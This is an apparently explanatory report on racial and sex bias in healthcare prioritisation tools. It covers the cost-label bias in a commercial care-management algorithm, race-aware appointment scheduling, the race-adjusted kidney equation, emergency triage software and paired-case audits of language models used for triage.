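According to the study's abstract, removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers moved patients across the cutoff themselves, not from a retrained model.

The researchers took a White patient above the 97th percentile and a Black patient below it, and swapped them if the White patient had fewer chronic conditions. They repeated this until Black and White patients at the margin were equally healthy. The top 3% of a sample this size is about 3,000 patient-years, so the swaps would raise the number for Black patients from roughly 530 to 1,400.

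A real algorithm would be unlikely to reach 46.5%, for two reasons. The swaps used the conditions that patients turned out to have that year, which nobody could know in advance. They also only replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients, so a very sick White patient below the cutoff could never gain a place. A programme that took the sickest people would admit some of those White patients too.

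The figure is therefore best read as a measure of how badly the original ranking treated equally sick people at the cutoff. It describes automatic identification, not care received. Only 1.3% of patient-years in the sample led to enrolment, partly because of eligibility rules and doctors' choices.

### What happened when the label changed

A better guide to what a repaired algorithm might do comes from a set of experiments later in the study. The researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the remaining third. They trained all three in the same way and left out race each time. The models differed only in what they predicted:

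- total cost
- avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays
- health, measured by the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year

The researchers then looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
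| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubles the Black share of the top group. The selected patients then account for 12.1% of the hospital's costs rather than 16.5%, but for almost the same share of avoidable costs and a considerably larger share of the illness.

The fair comparison is between the models at 26.7% and 14.1%, which differ only in their label. The commercial algorithm's 17.7% isn't a proper baseline because its developers trained it on national data. The experiments are the study's strongest evidence about the cause of the bias. If the inputs or the training method had been the main cause, changing only the label would not have changed the result so much.

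A developer might also get little warning of the bias. All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so a team that compared only their overall accuracy could have defended choosing any of them.

### How much the doctors corrected

Doctors reviewed many of the patients, so the score alone did not decide who joined the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much difference this review made by comparing the people who enrolled with groups of the same size they selected using simple rules.

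| How the 1.3% were chosen | Black share | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Most predicted conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted conditions | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

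For the random rule, the researchers kept the real enrolment rate at each percentile of the score and drew names without regard to race or health. The resulting group was 18.3% Black, compared with 19.2% of the patients actually enrolled. They conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the algorithm's bias. Even that may overstate the correction, because they report no statistically significant difference (P = 0.83).

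The doctors could have enrolled a much larger share of Black patients without overriding the scores. If they had chosen the patients with the most predicted conditions from among those with similar scores, 26.9% of the group would have been Black. The patients who actually enrolled had about as many chronic conditions as randomly chosen patients would have had.

This is an imperfect test of medical judgement, because enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance was continuous. Doctors may also have known who was likely to accept help, something the data didn't record. But these numbers should worry a hospital that relies on doctors to catch a biased score. The doctors saw one patient at a time, and the bias shows up only when someone compares many patients with the same score.

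### The manufacturer's own test

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the company that made the algorithm. The company repeated the analysis on its national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients.

The company and the researchers then tried replacing future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. They kept the same patients, inputs and training process, still excluding race. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

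The replication is persuasive because the company had a strong incentive to look for a mistake. It also means the main finding doesn't depend on one hospital's patients or record-keeping.

The 84% figure is a total across the whole dataset, so it can't be compared directly with the gap of one condition per person at the hospital's cutoff. Some improvement was also to be expected, because the new label included health and the researchers judged the result by counting health conditions. The test used past records, and nobody has shown that patients got better care because of the new label.

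### If the programme is meant to save money

UnitedHealth Group, which owns the algorithm's maker, defended the algorithm by saying that it predicted cost well, "which is what it was designed to do" (Government Technology, *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*). This defence has some merit, because hospitals run care-management programmes partly to reduce spending. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost as the label reasonable for that reason.

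However, total cost is a poor target even for a hospital that only wants to save money. These programmes work by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and they often increase spending on primary care and help at home. A patient whose bills come from planned surgery may be expensive but offer little opportunity for savings.

The retraining experiments support this. The model that predicted avoidable cost selected patients who accounted for 21.5% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for the model that predicted total cost. It also raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%. This suggests that the hospital didn't have to choose between fairness and savings, at least for that part of the gap. Predicting chronic conditions instead would raise the Black share further, but the selected patients would account for less of the avoidable cost.

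### Need is not the same as benefit

A harder objection is that the programme may not help the sickest patients most. Someone with six advanced illnesses may gain little from a nurse's telephone calls, while someone with two illnesses and badly controlled blood sugar may gain a lot. To choose the people who would benefit most, a hospital would have to estimate how each patient would fare with and without the programme.

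Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge this. Health systems avoid the problem by assuming that people with the greatest needs will benefit the most, and the study makes the same assumption when it treats a sicker patient as having the better claim to a place. Because it doesn't measure anyone's benefit, it can't show how many Black patients would have lived longer or stayed out of hospital under a different algorithm.

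The objection doesn't justify using the cost score, though. Predicted spending is no better than illness as a measure of who would benefit, and nobody has produced evidence that White patients gained more from the programme than Black patients with the same score. The blood tests give some reason to suspect that Black patients gained more. They had more uncontrolled diabetes and high blood pressure, and regular attention from a nurse can improve both.

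The hospital would need a trial to settle the matter, or at least good data on how similar patients fared inside and outside the programme. Katherine Baicker, a health economist, told the same Senate hearing that algorithms could help predict who is most likely to benefit from care. Such a model would be a better basis for choosing patients than cost or a count of illnesses, but its labels could also be biased if doctors recorded improvement more reliably for some groups than for others.

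### Diagnoses depend on access too

The study's main measure of health is a count of diagnosed conditions, which will be too low for patients who have trouble seeing a doctor. Using this count to correct another proxy may seem odd, since both depend on access to care.

This error probably makes the study understate its central finding. Missed diagnoses among Black patients would make them look healthier than they are, so the real gap at a given score would be larger than 4.8 conditions against 3.8. This fits the national diabetes data that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used, in which doctors' diagnoses understated Black patients' risk. But the error could run the other way, because Black patients spent more days in hospital (0.78 a year against 0.50), and hospital stays give doctors more chances to record a chronic illness.

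The laboratory results reduce this problem but don't remove it. A high blood sugar reading doesn't depend on whether a doctor has recorded diabetes, but someone still had to order the test. Still, only a fairly odd pattern of testing would make Black patients look sicker on blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia all at once.

The objection is more serious for the proposed fix, because a model that predicts recorded conditions will underestimate the needs of people with unrecorded ones. The 26.7% in the retraining experiment may therefore still be too low, and no one can tell the right figure from these data.

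### Beyond one hospital

The manufacturer's replication addresses much of the concern about using a single site, but it covers only the gap in chronic conditions and the new label. The laboratory results, the comparison of three labels and the evidence on doctors all come from one academic hospital. Doctors elsewhere might get different information with the score, or have more time to consider it.

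National survey data provides a separate check. The Medical Expenditure Panel Survey is a US government survey that follows households for two years and records their health, care and spending. In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy (2019) examined Black and White participants who joined in 2015. In their second year, spending averaged about $4,000 for Black participants and $5,900 for White participants. The top tenth of spenders included 7.1% of Black participants and 10.7% of White participants.

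Black participants who did reach the top tenth were sicker than the White participants in it. They had 3.8 conditions from the survey's list of major illnesses, compared with 3.5 for White participants, and spent 4.9 nights in hospital, compared with 2.6.

The researchers then built a model of the kind a care programme might use. They trained it on the group that joined in 2014 to predict who would be in the top tenth of spenders a year later, and tested it on the 2015 group.

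| Patients the model selected | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each group selected | 10.7% | 6.8% |
| Major conditions | 4.89 | 5.18 |
| Emergency visits the next year | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Nights in hospital the next year | 1.32 | 2.58 |
| Average spending the next year | $17,800 | $16,200 |

Black participants were less likely to be selected, and those the model selected were sicker but cost less. The model used race as an input and left out past spending, but neither choice prevented the problem. Some other models also leave out past spending. Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm, describes risk scores called MARA that exclude prior cost so as not to inflate the scores of people who get too much treatment because their care is poor. That is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't correct a model trained to predict spending.

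The survey supports the hospital study less strongly than it might appear to. Among the people the model selected, Black participants had about 6% more conditions than White participants, compared with 26.3% more in the hospital study. The two studies used different lists of conditions and different cutoffs, which may explain some of the gap. In the whole survey population, Black participants reported slightly fewer major conditions than White participants (1.8 against 1.97), although they rated their physical health as worse.

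The pattern was also weaker in the group that joined a year earlier. Among the top tenth of spenders in that group, Black participants had 3.74 conditions and White participants 3.69, and Black participants made fewer emergency visits. Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy call their work preliminary and report no margins of error. Their findings suggest that the bias can arise in data from across the country, but do not show that it is as large everywhere as it was in one hospital.

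They also tried a repair that still uses spending as the label but weights the training examples so that race and high spending are no longer associated. The new model selected 11% of Black participants and 9.9% of White participants, and the groups it selected were much closer in health, with 4.84 and 4.96 conditions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on high spenders and its accuracy on everyone else, fell from just under 73% to a little over 71%. The researchers still say that predicting health directly would obviously be preferable.

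Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used risk algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost, which is another reason to think the problem went beyond a single product.

Neither dataset provides much evidence about other groups. The hospital study's main comparison included only Black and White people, and the study couldn't examine combinations of race and ethnicity. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* (Runquist, 2026) finds that the evidence is still most extensive on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups. Disability has received even less attention. Mark Sendak, who co-leads a network of health organisations working on AI, told senators in 2024 that almost no empirical studies had looked for disability bias in algorithms then in use.

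### What the company and regulators did

The study didn't name the algorithm, but it was soon publicly identified as Impact Pro, a product of UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum. Optum thanked the researchers for confirming that its cost model predicted cost, but called their conclusions "misleading". As Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, the company argued that the cost score was only one of many pieces of information for selecting patients, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most.

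Optum is right that a hospital decides how to use a score, and this hospital chose to identify everyone above the 97th percentile automatically. But the appeal to doctors' judgement is weak, given what the doctors at this hospital did. Nobody disputed the accuracy of the cost predictions. In his Senate evidence, Obermeyer puts some of the responsibility on developers, many of whom describe a prediction of cost as a measure of "health risks" or "health needs". A hospital that buys a product with that description may not realise that it is ranking people by predicted cost.

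The heads of New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, the day the study appeared in print, telling the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. According to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not". The inquiry doesn't appear to have led to a published finding. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* reports that the financial services department later told the insurers it supervises not to use AI systems until they had assessed them for unfair discrimination.

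Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms* reports that he and Senator Cory Booker wrote in December 2019 to two federal agencies and to UnitedHealth, Blue Cross Blue Shield, Cigna, Humana and Aetna about bias in health care algorithms. The senators asked the insurers whether they routinely audited their algorithms for bias and whether diverse teams built them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Senators seek answers from CMS, private payers on potential racial bias*.

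### Whether the product changed

In 2019 the researchers said they were working unpaid with the manufacturer and hoped to include the improvements in a future version. The clearest public account of what happened next is Obermeyer's testimony at a February 2024 hearing, printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026). He said that he and the company's technical staff had rebuilt the algorithm to predict a different outcome, which made it much less biased, but that it was "not totally clear" whether the company was selling the new version or the original.

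He said that none of the companies that sold cost-predicting algorithms for health decisions had publicly disavowed them, and that he had seen no evidence that anyone had withdrawn them. In his written evidence, he went further and stated that many of the biased algorithms were still in use.

The number of people affected is uncertain. The 2019 study cites industry estimates that organisations apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the US each year. At the hearing, Obermeyer told senators the figure was 150 million. Wyden then suggested that 100 million patients were still suffering discrimination, and Obermeyer replied only that he believed the algorithms were still in use. All these figures describe how many people the tools scored. Most of those people were never near a cutoff, so the number who lost a place because of the bias must be far smaller, and nobody has estimated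 it.

Obermeyer asked Congress to make developers state exactly what their algorithms predict, and to have others check the predictions on new data, both overall and for each protected group. Neither step would require a company to reveal how its model works. He disclosed that he had co-founded Dandelion Health, a company that offers such checks for free with charitable funding.

He returned to the subject in June 2026 on KFF's podcast *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), to discuss how far the industry had come since the study. His recent research suggests that a better label alone is not enough. The heart disease models he built with Schubert and Håkansson predicted a medical outcome instead of cost, but they still failed for patients whom doctors had not tested. A hospital that replaces spending with a measure of illness therefore also needs to know which patients' illnesses are missing from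 its records.

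## Do other healthcare sorting tools show the same problem?

Several other healthcare tools have put Black patients at a disadvantage, but for different reasons. The algorithm in the 2019 study predicted spending, although hospitals wanted to know about illness. Appointment software can predict exactly what a clinic wants to know and still make Black patients wait longer because of how the clinic uses the prediction. A standard kidney equation explicitly included race, which made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than those of White patients with the same test result. Emergency departments are a more hopeful case because nurses there were triaging patients unequally before any software arrived, so a tool could narrow the gap. Early results from one such tool suggest that it might, though the evidence on race is slight.

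### Double-booking the patients most likely to stay away

Clinics lose time when patients miss appointments, so some book two people into the same slot. Scheduling software estimates each patient's chance of not turning up and double-books the patients with the highest chances. If both patients come, one has to wait, and this can delay the next appointment too.

Suppose a clinic has 20-minute slots and needs to double-book one of them. Patients in group A miss 10% of their appointments and patients in group B miss 30%.

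| Who shares the slot | Chance that both come | Average wait this causes |
|---|---|---|
| Two patients from group A | 81% | 16.2 minutes |
| One from each group | 63% | 12.6 minutes |
| Two patients from group B | 49% | 9.8 minutes |

Two patients from group B cause the least waiting, so the software picks them. Its predictions are correct and the clinic runs more smoothly, but all of the waiting falls on members of group B who keep their appointments.

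Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied this problem at a large specialty clinic whose Black patients were more likely to miss appointments. They found that state-of-the-art scheduling methods made the Black patients in the clinic's data wait about 30% longer. These methods minimize a cost, which is a weighted sum of all patients' waiting time, the doctor's overtime and the doctor's idle time. A minute of waiting adds the same amount to the cost whoever waits, so spreading the delays more evenly does not in itself lower the cost.

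This gap comes from acting on a probability that is right on average but wrong about many of the people who turn up. Label bias doesn't explain it, because the clinic wants to know who will miss an appointment, and the model predicts exactly that. Under the Oracle Test, a perfect forecast of missed appointments would remove the waiting, because the clinic would only double-book people who weren't coming. Perfectly forecasting spending would still leave the gap between equally sick patients.

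Appointment data can reflect earlier disadvantage, since people may miss appointments because they can't get a lift or leave work. In *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022) use appointment scheduling to argue that even an unbiased algorithm can produce racially biased results from such data. Their title refers to "decoupling" machine learning from optimisation, which means separating the prediction from the decision, so a clinic can change the schedule without changing the prediction.

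Samorani and colleagues did this by changing the cost that the software minimises. Leaving out the weights, the two versions are:

Standard: everyone's waiting time + overtime + idle time

Race-aware: waiting time of the racial group expected to wait longest + overtime + idle time

The second version can't gain efficiency by moving delays onto the group that already waits longest. In the made-up clinic, sharing the slot between the groups would spread the waiting but raise it from 9.8 minutes to 12.6. A real clinic has many slots to rearrange, and the researchers found that the race-aware version removed the racial gap while staying about as efficient as the standard method. They also tried methods that did not use race explicitly, but none was both fair and efficient. To remove the gap without losing efficiency, a clinic therefore has to know its patients' race and use it.

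The 30% figure comes from schedules for one clinic's patients. It shows that ordinary scheduling methods can produce a large gap, but the size of the gap at other clinics will depend on how much they overbook and how much attendance varies among their patients.

### A kidney equation that included race

Developers of some medical tools include race deliberately. WFSU News' *Race-adjusted medical test scores harm Black patients* (2026) reports that giving Black and White patients different scores for identical test results was standard practice for decades. The best-known example is an equation that estimates kidney function.

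Laboratories estimate kidney function by measuring creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. An equation combines the creatinine level with the patient's age and sex to give an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood, with lower figures meaning worse function. The 2009 version of a standard equation, known as CKD-EPI, also multiplied the result by 1.159 for every Black patient, because Black participants in its developers' studies had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function.

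The multiplier mattered most near a cutoff. In the US, an adult who isn't yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a donated kidney once their eGFR is 20 or lower. Suppose a White patient and a Black patient both have a figure of 18 based on creatinine, age and sex. The White patient would qualify, but the multiplier would raise the Black patient's result to 20.9 (18 × 1.159), and that patient wouldn't qualify until the unadjusted figure fell to 17.3. If it fell by 3 points a year, the drop from 20 to 17.3 would take about 11 months. Waiting time counts towards getting a kidney, so starting later also means a lower place in the queue.

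The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the eGFR calculation delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years. It could also delay earlier care, because doctors use eGFR cutoffs when deciding whom to refer to a kidney specialist.

This kind of bias is much easier to find than the kind Obermeyer and colleagues found in their 2019 study, which was not written into the algorithm and took thousands of patients' records to detect. Anyone who read the equation could see the race term, and a paired test would have exposed it at once. The equation stayed in use because doctors thought the difference was medically justified.

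A new version of the equation dropped race in 2021. Its developers refitted the whole formula rather than just removing the multiplier. On average, the new equation slightly underestimates Black patients' kidney function and slightly overestimates other patients'. The change did not restore waiting time that patients had already lost. From January 2023, the US transplant network required hospitals to identify Black patients whom the old equation had delayed and credit them with the missing time.

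Adoption of the 2021 equation has been slow. McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity* that health systems have taken it up unevenly. The American Society of Nephrology was still promoting it nationally in September 2026 through its *Diagnostic Excellence* toolkit. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations called for a nationwide move to race-free estimates in medication decisions, where kidney function affects which drugs and doses are safe. A patient could therefore have one estimate for diagnosis and another for a prescription.

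KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race. But a new formula helps a patient only if it leads to a better decision. For example, taking race out of the urinary-infection calculator for young children brought them no overall benefit that researchers could detect.

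Removing race from a formula can also change a ranking for reasons unrelated to the quality of care. Medicare publishes mortality ratings for dialysis centres, which patients may use to choose where to go. The ratings compare the number of deaths at a centre with the number expected for its patients. For example, a centre with 21 deaths in a year would look worse than average if the expected number were 20, but better than average if removing race from the formula raised that number to 22.

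This will soon matter in practice because Medicare officials stopped collecting some race and ethnicity data in July 2025. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations could have big* (2026) describes an analysis which found that dropping race and ethnicity could make thousands of dialysis centres appear to perform better or worse. Whether race belongs in a formula depends partly on what it is used for. The kidney equation used race to assess a patient, while the dialysis formula used it to compare centres fairly.

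### Unequal triage before the software

A triage tool has to be compared with the nurses who would otherwise decide alone. The best evidence on their decisions comes from a Californian study by Sax and colleagues, in which Black patients were 18.5% more likely to be undertriaged than White patients. Because undertriage was rare, the difference comes to roughly six extra cases per 1,000 visits. Basu (2026) points out in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* that this is a small number for one nurse on one shift, but that 176,131 patients in the study were undertriaged.

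Basu also highlights some of the study's less-quoted results. Nurses undertriaged Black men 41% more often than White women. Patients who had recently been in intensive care were 37% more likely than others to be rated too low, even though their records should have been a warning. About a third of the people who turned out to need a lifesaving intervention did not get either of the two most urgent ratings when they arrived.

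Black patients in the same study also had a 4.6% higher relative risk of overtriage (Clinician.com, 2024). In the study of children's behavioural-health visits, overtriage occurred in more than half of visits and undertriage in about one in twelve. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* reports that both were more likely for Black children than for White children. The adjusted odds of undertriage were 28% higher for Black children and 46% higher for Hispanic children, according to BlackDoctor's *Why Over- and Undertriage Disproportionately Affects Black and Hispanic Children*.

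If nurses only gave Black patients less priority, undertriage should rise and overtriage should fall. A rise in both suggests that nurses also judge how ill Black patients are less accurately. If software uniformly rates one group too low, a hospital could correct it by moving everyone in that group up a level, but only better information about each patient will reduce errors in both directions.

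Earlier studies have repeatedly found that Black patients get less urgent triage ratings than White patients and wait longer for a doctor, according to *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025). Some of this may come from nurses favouring White patients who aren't very ill. When researchers compared nurses' ratings with an algorithm's, they found the largest disparities among patients whom the algorithm rated lower-risk. Nurses gave extra urgency to stable White patients more often than to Black and Hispanic patients with similar symptoms. The disparities were smaller or absent among patients whom both the nurse and the algorithm rated high-risk.

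However, very ill patients can also face racial disparities. *Investigating racial disparities within an emergency department rapid-triage system* examined a department that sent some patients to a separate fast-track area. Among high-acuity patients, Black patients were 40% more likely to be sent there. In Salt Lake City, *Racial Disparities in Door-to-Clinician Time for Cardiac Chest Pain* found racial and ethnic differences in how quickly patients saw a clinician, even among those whose chest pain turned out to come from the heart.

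The triage scale probably isn't the whole cause. *Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language* notes that hospitals without the ESI are also more likely to send Black and Hispanic patients to lower-acuity areas than White patients with the same complaint. Some of the delay also happens after triage. Yale Daily News' *Black, Hispanic and low-income patients deprioritized in YNHH emergency room lines* describes a study by Yale researchers of more than 90,000 cases between 2017 and 2020 in which a patient at Yale New Haven Hospital was seen ahead of someone who should have gone first. Black, Hispanic and Spanish-speaking patients, and those with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, were more likely to be passed over. Hazar Khidir, one of the researchers, told the paper that the problem was "not just a triage nurse being racist toward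 a patient". More accurate triage levels can't fix delays that occur because staff don't follow the queue.

### Giving nurses a second opinion

R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues later tested whether software could help in the Yale health system. They studied emergency departments before and after nurses began using the tool that Levin and colleagues describe, which suggests a triage level from a patient's predicted chances of intensive care, emergency surgery and admission. *What if AI ran ER triage?* explains that the tool is not a large language model.

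Patients moved through the departments faster after the change. *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2025), a notice for a talk by the researchers, reports that the time to initial care fell by 33%, and by 17.3% for critically ill patients. It also reports that 18.7% of patients in the middle of the scale moved safely to another level. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?*, nurses using the tool were also better at recognising patients who needed admission, surgery or intensive care.

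Those are large improvements for a queue, probably because with fewer patients in the middle of the scale, staff can send more of them straight to a fast track and free up beds for the rest. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from that of other changes over the same period, such as staffing, the number of patients or other efforts to shorten waits. A trial that introduced the tool at randomly chosen departments first would give a firmer answer.

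The team reported on equity separately in a three-page article, *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), which used data from the Yale system. Three of the seven researchers list an affiliation with Beckman Coulter Diagnostics, the company behind the tool. Sensitivity, the share of severely ill patients whom triage identifies as urgent, rose by 7.7 percentage points for Black patients and 2.4 points for White patients, according to AI CERTs' *Racial Disparity Report spotlights AI triage inequities*.

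If sensitivity was lower for Black patients to begin with, as AI CERTs indicates, a difference of 5.3 points would close a good part of the gap. The figures deserve caution because AI CERTs sells training courses and reports them second-hand, without margins of error. The direction is more believable than the exact size, since Becker's Hospital Review also describes the gains in detecting severe illness as largest for marginalised groups, but that description comes from an advertisement for the researchers' own talk. To show that the tool made the queue fairer, the hospitals would also have to compare overtriage and actual waiting times for each group.

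There is good reason to expect some improvement. Jeremiah Hinson of Johns Hopkins University, where researchers developed the tool, told Clinician.com that the team left out race and ethnicity because an algorithm trained on biased decisions will make similarly biased ones. Leaving out race can't do much by itself, because other inputs reveal it. The choice of label probably matters more. A model trained to copy nurses' triage levels would learn to rate Black patients too low, whereas this one predicts what happens to patients afterwards, such as needing emergency surgery, which depends far less on a nurse's first impression.

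Admission is a weaker label because doctors decide whom to admit and may admit equally ill patients at different rates. The tool relies on it to choose among levels 3 to 5, where most patients are. Any bias in past admissions would show up mainly in those levels, and measuring sensitivity for severe illness would not reveal it.

Missing records could also have undone the benefit, since the tool uses patients' existing medical problems and some people have few on file. Researchers tested a triage tool of this type by measuring how much accuracy it lost when information about medical problems was missing. The loss was small for every racial group, and slightly larger for White patients than for Black patients. Incomplete records do bias some models, but a triage tool also uses vital signs and the patient's main complaint, which a nurse collects from everyone who comes in.

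### Few tools have been checked

Most other triage models have much less evidence behind them. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and telehealth triage. Four studies that predicted critical illness or deterioration in adults had a combined AUC of 0.874. The reviewers estimated that such models could prevent 12 to 38 missed cases of critical illness per 10,000 visits, while causing 45 to 120 extra false alarms.

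Those estimates depend on assumptions about how common critical illness is and where a hospital sets its cutoff. The review's equity findings are also projections, so they don't show whether any group of patients got better or worse care. A high AUC doesn't show that either, because a model can rank patients well overall while missing more of the sick patients in one group than in another.

Some researchers are trying to improve triage with AI. Dana Sax, who led the California study, has worked on a machine-learning tool to support triage nurses. AHRQ's *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department* quotes Sax naming equity as one of the tool's possible benefits. A 2026 protocol, *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, describes another project, which aims to make triage more accurate.

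AI triage has been studied less in general practice than in hospitals. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of 22 studies of AI-supported triage. Nineteen used real patient data from emergency departments or hospitals. The other three concerned primary care but relied on written cases or interviews, so none tested AI triage on real patients in routine general practice. Few studies in the field report results by age, ethnicity, language or income, and almost none look at combinations such as older patients from a particular ethnic group.

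Alamoudi and colleagues report that online consultation requests to English general practices rose from about 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million in October 2025. Some of these online systems use AI, which often has to work from the patient's own description, without a nurse to take vital signs or notice that someone looks unwell. Alamoudi and colleagues warn that the software may underestimate how urgently people need care if they describe their symptoms differently because of their culture or language.

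## Do language models triage identical patients differently?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often change a patient's triage level when researchers change only the patient's sex, race or another personal detail. How often this happens and whom it favours depend on the model and the detail. Several models rate a case as more urgent when the patient is described as Black rather than White, and some rate women as less urgent than men. A patient who is about to get worse can move down the queue if described as a heavy user of the emergency department. All these results come from experiments on written cases or past records, so they don't show what has happened to patients in hospitals that use a language model for triage.

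A conventional triage tool, such as the one Levin and colleagues describe, uses a fixed list of inputs. A language model takes free text as input, so any word in the record can affect its output. Researchers use paired tests to look for such effects.

Many of these tests use MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of about 425,000 emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019. It holds each patient's complaint, vital signs, medicines and nurse-assigned triage level. Researchers turn these fields into a short written case, or vignette. The database contains no names, so researchers who test the effect of a name have to invent one. Because so many studies use this one hospital's records, they provide less independent evidence than studies of different hospitals would.

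### One patient, two levels

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) print one of their cases in full in *Disparity Laundering*. A 47-year-old man has had a fever since a procedure two days earlier, and he once had a sudden cardiac arrest. He has no cough, chest pain or other symptoms. He is a "White male" in one version and a "Black male" in the other, and the text is otherwise identical. The researchers gave each version to five copies of Qwen3, an open model that anyone can download and run.

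All five copies put the White version at ESI level 3. Three put the Black version at level 2, and the other two at level 3.

A nurse following the ESI's questions could reach either answer. The man doesn't need an immediate lifesaving intervention, so he isn't level 1. The next question is whether his situation is high-risk. A fever soon after a procedure can mean a serious infection, and his heart history makes an infection more dangerous, so a nurse could reasonably choose level 2. A nurse who didn't think him high-risk would count the resources he needs. He needs two, blood tests and intravenous antibiotics, which makes him level 3. In a department that takes level-2 patients straight to evaluation, he would have to wait if the second nurse triaged him.

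Nobody knows which triage level was right, and the vignette omits the vital signs that might have settled it. The five copies also disagreed about the version with the Black patient, even though they had read the same words, so one case like this could be chance.

### Flips that would have happened anyway

Language models usually generate text partly at random. Even with the randomness turned off, the same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. If a model's triage decision changes in 10% of cases when identical cases are run again, a 12% change rate after switching the patient's sex is only weak evidence that sex affects the decision.

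*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) is one of the largest tests of whether a patient's sex affects triage. The researchers used MIMIC-IV-ED to build 9,346 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's sex, pronouns and first name. They gave the cases to five models under four sets of instructions, producing 374,275 evaluations. With ordinary instructions, the flip rate, or share of pairs in which the two patients were triaged differently, ranged from 9.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super. All five models exceeded the 5% that the researchers had allowed in advance for random variation.

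They checked that allowance on only one of the five models, Google's Gemini-3-Flash. When they gave it 500 cases twice, its answer changed in 2 of the 499 usable pairs, or 0.4%.

In their results, though, one set of instructions provides a rough check on the others because it came with records that left out the patient's name, age and sex. The two versions of a case should then be identical, apart from any gendered word the researchers missed, so most of the remaining flips would be random variation.

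| Model | Flip rate after changing sex and name | Flip rate with name, age and sex hidden | Flips against women for each flip against men | Net disadvantage to women (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 4.4 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | −0.5 |
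| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | −1.8 |

Gemini's flips almost disappear when the patient's details are hidden and the two versions match, so nearly all of them were responses to the change of sex and name. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, hiding the details made no difference or increased the flips. Young and Matthews interpret all five flip rates as sensitivity to gender, but in these three models much of the flipping may come from unstable answers. The check is imperfect because hiding a patient's age may itself make a model's answers less stable. Still, the results don't justify concluding that sex changes Nemotron's decision for 44% of patients.

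Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, checked models for consistency before testing them for bias. They ran each of ten open models five times on the same 352 children's cases. Seven gave the same answers every time, and two were nearly as consistent. The tenth, a small medical model called MedGemma-4B-PT, gave the same triage level in all five runs for only 3.7% of cases, so the researchers dropped it.

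### Whom the flips disadvantage

If the differences are random, the woman should be rated less urgent about as often as the man. Bias would make one of them get the lower rating more often. A flip rate alone can't show this, because it only measures how often the two ratings differ.

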